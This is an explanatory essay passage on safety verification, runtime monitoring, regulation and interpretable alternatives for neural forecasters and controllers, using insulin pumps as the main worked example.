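All of these proofs concern a single forecast, but a pump's doses change the network's later inputs. To prove that glucose stays within limits overnight, a verifier has to compute, at each step, every dose the controller could give and then every state that a model of the patient could reach as a result.

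Small losses of precision matter much more in a closed loop because they can compound at each step. Suppose glucose is within 10 mg/dL of its target, and the controller adjusts insulin so that the difference, x, halves at each step. A verifier that tracks only ranges records x as between −10 and 10 and the correction as between −5 and 5, but not how the two are related. It has to allow for x = 10 with a correction of 5 in the wrong direction, so its range grows to ±15 after one step. After twelve steps, its range is about ±1,300, while the true range is about ±0.002. Closed-loop verifiers therefore keep track of how the correction depends on x.

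The extra difficulty is one reason closed-loop problems tend to involve small networks. The drone problem from the competition is to prove that the controller keeps the drone stable. The proposers replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that the verifier had only one kind of calculation to handle. A proof therefore applies to the imitation, and holds for the drone only if the imitation is close enough.

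The weak point of a safety proof for an insulin controller is its model of the patient. A proof that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL might assume that one unit of insulin lowers it by 20 to 40 mg/dL. The proof no longer applies on a day when exercise raises the effect to 50 mg/dL. An engineer can widen the assumed range, but the controller must then be safe both for a patient who responds weakly and for one who responds strongly, and there may be no controller that treats both well. Proofs about car controllers have the same problem, because the engineer must assume limits on how other drivers can move before any proof can succeed.

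Closed-loop testing is still worthwhile because it can reveal failures that checks of single forecasts would miss, such as the earlier controller's small excess of insulin at every step.

### Warnings three seconds ahead

Nobody can test or prove everything in advance, so many designs add a runtime monitor, which watches the system in use and warns of danger. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes monitors built for two simulated systems that steer by camera: an aircraft taxiing along a runway and a car keeping to its lane. In both, a neural network turns each image into a number that a simple controller uses for steering.

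The monitor doesn't look inside that network. It takes the network's recent outputs, conditions such as the weather, and a safety metric, which for the aircraft is

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5 metres

If y is zero or more, the aircraft has broken its safety requirement. The monitor is a second network that forecasts y for the next three seconds, roughly the time a person needs to take over. It predicts a range of possible values, so its designer can choose how cautious to be. A monitor that uses the median warns when a violation is more likely than not, while one that uses the 99.5th percentile warns when the chance is at least 0.5%.

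Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks, and a transformer did best overall. The table gives its precision (the share of warnings that were correct) and its recall (the share of violations it predicted).

| Requirement | Precision, median | Recall, median | Precision, 99.5th percentile | Recall, 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 99.3% | 98.5% | 92.4% | nearly 100% |
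| Aircraft heading within 5 degrees | 80.4% | 61.8% | 30.8% | 93.2% |
| Car within 5 m of the lane's centre | 88.0% | 62.7% | 60.5% | 98.5% |

The cautious setting caught far more violations of the heading requirement, but more than two-thirds of its warnings were false. A false warning on a runway may cause an unnecessary stop. A person who received false glucose alarms at that rate might start ignoring them.

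The first row probably overstates how well the method works. In many runs the steering network followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres to the side of the centreline as if it were the centreline. Once an aircraft has been 6 metres off course for a while, it is easy to forecast that it will still be 6 metres off three seconds later. A forecast that repeats the last value would be a useful comparison, but all four competing monitors were deep networks.

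Sharifi and colleagues also trained on the earlier part of each run and tested on its end. The results therefore show how well a monitor predicts the rest of a run it was partly trained on, which is easier than predicting a new run. The monitors generally predicted violations less accurately 12 seconds ahead than three seconds ahead.

A monitor for insulin dosing has to warn much earlier than one for steering, because a dose keeps lowering glucose for hours. To warn early enough, it has to solve much the same forecasting problem as the network it monitors, and it may learn the same mistakes if it is trained on the same data.

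### A fallback that nobody has to decipher

A warning helps only if a safe response is available. Sharifi and colleagues mention an emergency stop, or switching to a less efficient but trustworthy component, known as a fallback controller. For an insulin pump, this controller could deliver a preset background rate with no automatic boluses.

The system must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent harm. An insulin pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Suppose the invented patient, whose glucose falls by 30 mg/dL per unit of insulin, has a glucose of 100 mg/dL and 2 units still to act. Even if the pump stops completely, glucose will fall to about 40 mg/dL unless the patient eats.

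A simple guard can prevent this by limiting each dose before the pump delivers it. Let G be the current glucose, I the insulin still to act, u the dose that the network requests and s the fall in glucose per unit. The guard allows the dose only if

G − s·(I + u) ≥ 70

With G = 160, I = 1 and s = 30, the largest dose allowed is 2 units. If the network outputs 5, the pump gives 2. This limit holds whatever the network has learned, even if it has wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose, and an engineer can check the limit without examining the network's weights.

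The guard depends on s, however. If the patient's glucose actually falls by 45 per unit that day, the 2 extra units could take it to 25. Using s = 45 would prevent that, but it would allow only 1 unit, leaving high glucose untreated for longer. The guard also relies on the sensor being accurate, and it can't correct a network whose doses are always too small, so a real pump also needs a lower limit on insulin delivery.

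A strict guard reduces both the harm an opaque network can do and the benefit it can add. If the guard overrides most doses, most of the patient's treatment comes from the simple fallback rule. The network adds something only when its dose differs from the fallback's and the guard allows it, and the earlier questions about testing and proof still apply to those doses.

### What do regulators ask for?

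Official texts mostly ask for evidence that the whole product works, along with information for the people who use it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves insulin systems. Its most significant requirement, as Bagheri and colleagues summarise it, is that they must not make episodes of low or high glucose more frequent or more severe. The usual evidence is a clinical trial, which can measure common effects well but is too small to rule out rare failures. Following 100 people on a pump for six months gives about 18,000 patient-days. If a failure never occurs in that time, the trial bounds its rate at about 1 in 6,000 per patient-day. The FDA has also suggested that makers of infusion pumps submit assurance cases.

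In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The agencies ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available", which allows for cases where it isn't. The FDA also lets a manufacturer describe planned updates in advance, together with the tests each new version must pass. This shortens the approval process but doesn't supply the missing three million patient-days.

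Past approvals are weak evidence of how the agency would treat an insulin pump that forecasts glucose with an opaque model. Bagheri and colleagues listed four commercial systems with American or European approval in 2022, and described one of them, Control-IQ, as forecasting glucose with a simple linear regression.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further towards asking for explanations. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance rather than law, sets objectives for explaining a system to the engineers who develop or investigate it and to the crew who use it. EASA also anticipates that nobody may be able to explain a system well enough, and asks for measures that reduce the remaining risk, such as monitoring and a backup. Explaining an output after the system has produced it can help developers meet these objectives, so they aren't restricted to models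 that people can read directly.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification for road vehicles, developers make an assurance argument that errors in an AI component don't create unreasonable risk. The evidence covers the component's requirements, data, design, testing and behaviour in use. Explainability can support the argument, but the specification doesn't require the model to be interpretable.

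The EU AI Act legally requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document the design and the data, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Under the text adopted in 2024, AI is high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment, which would include an insulin pump's controller. Cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own approval laws.

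These duties have not yet started. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into regulated products.

The Act also requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. This requires much less than interpreting the model. A clinic can know that a forecast of "65 mg/dL in 30 minutes" means low blood glucose is likely, how often such forecasts are wrong, and which patients they haven't been tested on, without knowing how the network arrived at 65.

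None of the four bodies of rules therefore requires a model to be interpretable. A manufacturer may use an opaque network if the other evidence is strong enough, but the rules mostly do not specify how much evidence is enough.

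## Would a model that is readable from the start do as well?

A manufacturer that is allowed to use an opaque network still has to decide whether to use one. That decision would be easy if a readable model could forecast just as well.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a model that is readable from the start often does as well as a black box. She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her reasons are that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the inputs have natural meanings, and that people who can read a model notice mistakes in its data, and fixing them improves the next version.

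Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results exposed faulty data and false assumptions, and in the end the most accurate models were sparse and had meaningful inputs. She also discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. It needs more than 130 entries per person but is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. If 1% of entries are mistyped at random, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error.

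De Felice and colleagues make a similar case for time series. They think the trade-off is overstated, and they question whether all of deep learning's reported gains reflect real generalisation or whether some come from overfitting to benchmarks.

Sutton (2019) takes the opposing view in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluding from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His premise is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Built-in human knowledge helps while computation is fixed, but Sutton argues that far more computation becomes available in slightly longer than a typical research project. His examples include chess and Go. Developers of time-series foundation models follow the same reasoning when they train on huge collections, such as the 47.5 million series used for TiRex.

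### A weighted sum against a transformer

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) introduced DLinear to challenge the transformers of the time. DLinear uses a moving average to split a series into a trend and a remainder, applies one linear layer to each, and adds the results. When it predicts 96 future values from 336 past ones, the two layers have 64,512 weights. The moving average is also a weighted sum, so the model reduces to 32,256 weights, one for each pair of a past and a future value.

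*FITS* (2023) does something similar with frequencies. The model subtracts the mean, converts the series into waves with a Fourier transform, discards the fastest waves, applies one linear layer of complex numbers, and converts the result back into a series. Multiplying by a complex number changes a wave's height and timing. For example, a factor of size 0.9 and angle 30 degrees turns a daily wave of height 20 into one of height 18, shifted by two hours. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) classes FITS as a linear model too.

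DLinear and FITS both rival transformers on standard benchmarks, and Yıldırım notes that FITS uses less than a hundredth as many parameters as the transformer baselines. *OLinear* (2025) reports that replacing self-attention with its linear module consistently improves transformer forecasters. That result comes from the module's own developers, and a network built from linear modules isn't necessarily readable.

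Even a plain weighted sum is only partly readable, because neighbouring readings are nearly identical and so their individual weights mean little. *Neural Fourier Modelling* (2024) points out that FITS can't model several variables together and loses accuracy by discarding fast changes. A glucose forecaster with these limits couldn't use insulin data and might smooth away a brief low.

Durstewitz and colleagues compared forecasting models, including foundation models. The table shows some of the models' short-term errors, scaled by the error of a simple forecast. AutoARIMA fits a short linear formula to each series. The piecewise-linear column gives the better of two small recurrent networks, chosen after seeing the results. TiRex had no further training on these series.

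| Series | AutoARIMA | Piecewise-linear | PatchTST | TiRex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | 1.46 | 1.61 | 4.78 | 1.46 |
| Road traffic | 2.16 | 1.90 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Cloud computing requests | 1.90 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Soil temperature | 2.60 | 1.62 | 3.19 | 1.91 |
| Air pressure | 4.63 | 4.66 | 5.63 | 4.75 |
| Brain scan (fMRI) | 2.59 | 4.88 | 3.60 | 2.53 |
| EEG | 2.37 | 1.95 | 3.50 | 2.46 |
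| Airline passengers | 1.25 | 5.55 | 6.31 | 1.43 |

AutoARIMA beat PatchTST on seven of the eight series. Against TiRex, it won on three, lost on four and tied on one. TiRex's large win on road traffic may be partly due to the other traffic data in its training collection. Picking the best of five foundation models for each series would beat the results in both readable columns on six series, but nobody can make that choice in advance.

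Eight series are too few to answer the question, and Durstewitz and colleagues also credit TiRex with leading results on the larger GIFT-Eval benchmark. The standard benchmarks are also poor tests, because Yıldırım's one-layer transformer did about as well on them as the deeper published version, which suggests that they don't require much of what a complex model can do. They also measure average error, and PatchTST treats each variable separately, so success on them is little evidence that a model can use one variable to forecast another.

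Complex models help somewhat more with glucose prediction. In the benchmark described earlier, the best transformer's half-hour forecast error was about 2 mg/dL lower than that of ridge regression. Broad pretraining brought no visible advantage, since UniTS, the pretrained foundation model, did slightly worse than an ordinary LSTM.

### Finding a short equation

A weighted sum can't describe a system in which one quantity multiplies another. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016, searches for a differential equation that can:

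1. Estimate each variable's rate of change from neighbouring measurements.
2. List candidate terms, such as a constant, each variable, and products of two variables.
3. Find the weights on these terms that best reproduce the rates.
4. Set small weights to zero, fit the rest again, and repeat until the list stops shrinking.

For the Lorenz equations, products of up to two variables give ten candidate terms in each of three equations, or 30 weights. The true equations use only seven:

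dx/dt = −10x + 10y

dy/dt = 28x − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Someone who recovers these can check every term and calculate what the system will do outside the recorded data.

Frequent sampling makes step 1 harder. Suppose each glucose reading has an independent error of about 5 mg/dL. The difference between two readings then has an error of about 7 mg/dL, so the estimated rate is off by about 1.4 mg/dL per minute when readings are five minutes apart and by about 7 when they are one minute apart. For comparison, a fall of 2 mg/dL per minute is fast. Smoothing the readings first reduces this error but also hides some real changes.

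Favouring short equations can also lead to the wrong one. For the invented patient's meals, a single term of +10 per unit of insulin fits as well as the two true terms, so a method that favours fewer terms will choose the single term. But a doctor reading the equation can see the mistake immediately, whereas finding it in an LSTM takes a separate test.

De Felice and colleagues object that SINDy assumes its inputs are already meaningful. For example, glucose monitors don't measure the insulin still acting, so someone has to calculate it and add it to the inputs. Formanek, De Brouwer and colleagues relax the requirement for complete knowledge by building known forms of equation into a network (*Identification of Hidden Clusters of Time Series with Hybrid Neural Networks*). They report better reconstruction and interpretability than with black-box models.

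### Calculating where a network comes to rest

A piecewise-linear recurrent network may still be possible to analyze when nobody knows the right terms. Mathematicians understand linear systems completely, but they can't use them to produce stable oscillations, several separate resting states or chaos. A piecewise-linear network can produce all of these while remaining linear within each region of its state space.

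One design, the almost-linear recurrent network, updates its state by

zₜ = A·zₜ₋₁ + W·φ(zₜ₋₁) + h

where φ applies ReLU to P of the state's numbers and leaves the others unchanged. Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives 2ᴾ regions. Within a region, the update simplifies to zₜ = B·zₜ₋₁ + h, where B combines A with the active parts of W. Its resting state, or fixed point, is

z* = (I − B)⁻¹·h

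where I is the identity matrix. This counts only if z* lies inside the region. It is stable if every eigenvalue of B, which measures how the update stretches the state, is smaller than 1 in size.

Take an invented machine whose temperature z, in degrees above a reference level, follows

zₜ = 0.9·zₜ₋₁ + 0.3·ReLU(zₜ₋₁) − 1

| Region | Update | Resting state | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z below 0 | 0.9·z − 1 | −10 | Yes |
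| z above 0 | 1.2·z − 1 | 5 | No |

The machine cools from 4 degrees to 3.8 and eventually settles at −10, but from 6 degrees it warms to 6.2 and keeps heating. An engineer can calculate the danger threshold of 5 degrees from the weights without running a forecast, but the threshold is right only if the network has learned the machine correctly.

Durstewitz and colleagues show that this can work on simulated systems. After training on one short path from a chaotic system, a reconstruction model correctly located resting states that were absent from its training data.

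The calculation is manageable only with few ReLUs. Ten ReLUs give 1,024 regions, but 128 give about 3 × 10³⁸. Cycles are harder still, because a three-step cycle through 1,024 regions has about a billion possible sequences. The piecewise-linear networks in the comparison above have hundreds to thousands of parameters, while TiRex has tens of millions.

An engineer still needs to know what the numbers in the model's state represent. Some training methods tie the first few numbers to measured variables and leave the others free. With such a method, an engineer could find every resting state of a glucose model and know the glucose level at each, but not what the other numbers represent.

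### Forecasting through named concepts

De Felice and colleagues want the meanings built in. In their design for the overheating machine, the encoder turns temperature readings into two concepts, overheating (1 for yes, 0 for no) and thermal stress. The propagation step predicts the next values of stress and degradation, and a linear decoder combines the concepts into a failure forecast. Training minimises

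L = α·L_task + β·L_concept + γ·L_prop

The three terms measure errors in the failure forecast, the current concepts and the predicted future concepts. The last two need labels, though De Felice and colleagues suggest that labelling every nth time step might be enough.

Suppose overheating is 1 and stress is 12. The model adds 1 to stress, sets degradation to half the current stress, and calculates

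score = −8 + overheating + 0.4·(next stress) + 0.5·(next degradation)

The score is 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% probability of failure. If an engineer knows someone has just replaced the part, she can set current stress to 0, which lowers the score to −6.6 and the probability to 0.1%. De Felice and colleagues expect such a correction to update all later concept estimates, so that the engineer needn't repeat it at every step.

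The rules connecting the concepts still need care. Heat damage is irreversible, so the next stress value must be at least as large as the current one. De Felice and colleagues suggest a non-decreasing function for this reason, but such a function can still lower the stress. For example, the function 0.5·s is increasing, yet it halves the stress s at every step.

### What else the concepts carry

A concept can also carry information beyond what its label describes, which is called leakage. Suppose a different design reports overheating as a probability, and gives 0.91 for overheating machines from one factory and 0.93 for those from another. Both values mean "yes", so the concept is correct every time. But the second decimal also encodes the factory, and if the decoder multiplies the value by 100, that difference adds 2 points to the failure score. If an engineer agrees with the model and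 confirms the overheating by setting the value to exactly 1, she still raises the score by 9 or 7 points, depending on the factory.

Leakage differs from a reasoning shortcut because it can occur even when every concept prediction is right. Restricting concepts to 0 and 1 prevents leakage through the overheating concept, but thermal stress is continuous, so its decimals can still encode extra information.

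Information can also bypass the concepts. If the engineer's list leaves out something important, such as vibration, forecasts based only on the list are less accurate. Designers can add a residual path, which passes unnamed information directly to the output. But if that path adds 5 points to the forecast based on the old part's history, those points remain after the engineer resets the stress.

De Felice and colleagues cite residual paths as a way to recover full accuracy and preserve interpretability. They also acknowledge that leakage through these paths makes corrections less effective, and that controlling it in time series is an open problem. These claims are in tension because the concepts explain less as the residual path contributes more.

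The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from outside time series. De Felice and colleagues don't train a forecaster of their own. They cite image models that were as accurate as black boxes, and Steerling-8B, a concept-based language model whose developers say it matches models trained on 2 to 16 times more data. The closest evidence for glucose is the earlier one-participant study, in which giving an LSTM more meaningful insulin and carbohydrate inputs barely changed its accuracy, though the rest of the network remained opaque.

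### A transformer with most weights at zero

Another approach keeps the general architecture but removes most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

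They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and connections) that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. At equal overall training loss, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of a dense model's. Removing only the circuit's units from the full network made it much worse at the task.

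The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that extra text should dilute this average. Two brackets among 10 items give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. The model did fail on longer lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that reading a network can expose a fault that ordinary test cases miss.

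Making a model sparser reduced its capability when the total number of parameters was fixed. A larger model could recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Interpreting each of three circuits took roughly a day of a researcher's work, even though the team had picked tasks that looked simple.

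*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of the weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models. That fraction includes weights that are zero, which need no explanation, so the more informative claim is that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained too.

These results concern code, where a quotation mark is either present or absent. If a glucose forecaster were trained with most weights forced to zero, it might rely on the latest reading in one training run and the one before it in another. The network could also use insulin as a sign of a meal and drop the carbohydrate input. It would be easier to read, but sparsity alone wouldn't ensure that it represented insulin's effect correctly. Forecasters may need less capacity than language models, so sparse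 training may be practical for them even though it is too inefficient for the largest language models.

### Where each argument holds

Rudin's premise holds best when the important variables are known and measured. A short equation or a concept-based model should then lose little accuracy, although an equation that leaves out something important can still be less accurate, as the plain physiological model of glucose often was. Nobody has a complete list of concepts to label for EEG, but a piecewise-linear network doesn't need one, and it had the lowest EEG error in the table above.

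A week of readings from a new patient contains 2,016 glucose values but perhaps only 20 meals, which might be enough to fit four constants but not an LSTM's 200,000 weights. A foundation model can make up for the shortage of data by learning from many other patients. Sutton's argument is therefore plausible for forecasting what people usually do, as records accumulate.

The argument is weaker for the effect of insulin. A chess program can use extra computation to play more games against itself, but computation can't produce another record of how a patient responded to a dose. More records don't help either if every dose in them follows the same rule. A simulator can supply the missing cases, but only because people wrote what they know into its equations. Even some general forecasting models depend on simulators. Panda learned entirely from about 20,000 simulated systems, and DynaMix from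 34.

A forecast half an hour ahead depends mostly on recent readings, so a readable model loses little accuracy. Over very long runs, small piecewise-linear models often reproduce a system's statistics better than large forecasting models do. Choosing between a readable model and an opaque one is hardest over the few hours in which a meal and a dose act, because the readable model must get both effects right, while the opaque one may predict the usual outcome well without separating them.

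Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires a black box, but much of her experience is with tables of meaningful features. Suppose an opaque glucose alarm caught 80 of 100 lows and a readable one caught 70. Choosing the readable alarm would mean ten more lows without a warning. Reducing average error by 2 mg/dL is a much weaker reason to let an opaque network choose insulin doses, since it doesn't show that the network correctly predicts insulin's effect. A manufacturer could use the opaque network for the alarm and a readable model for the doses.
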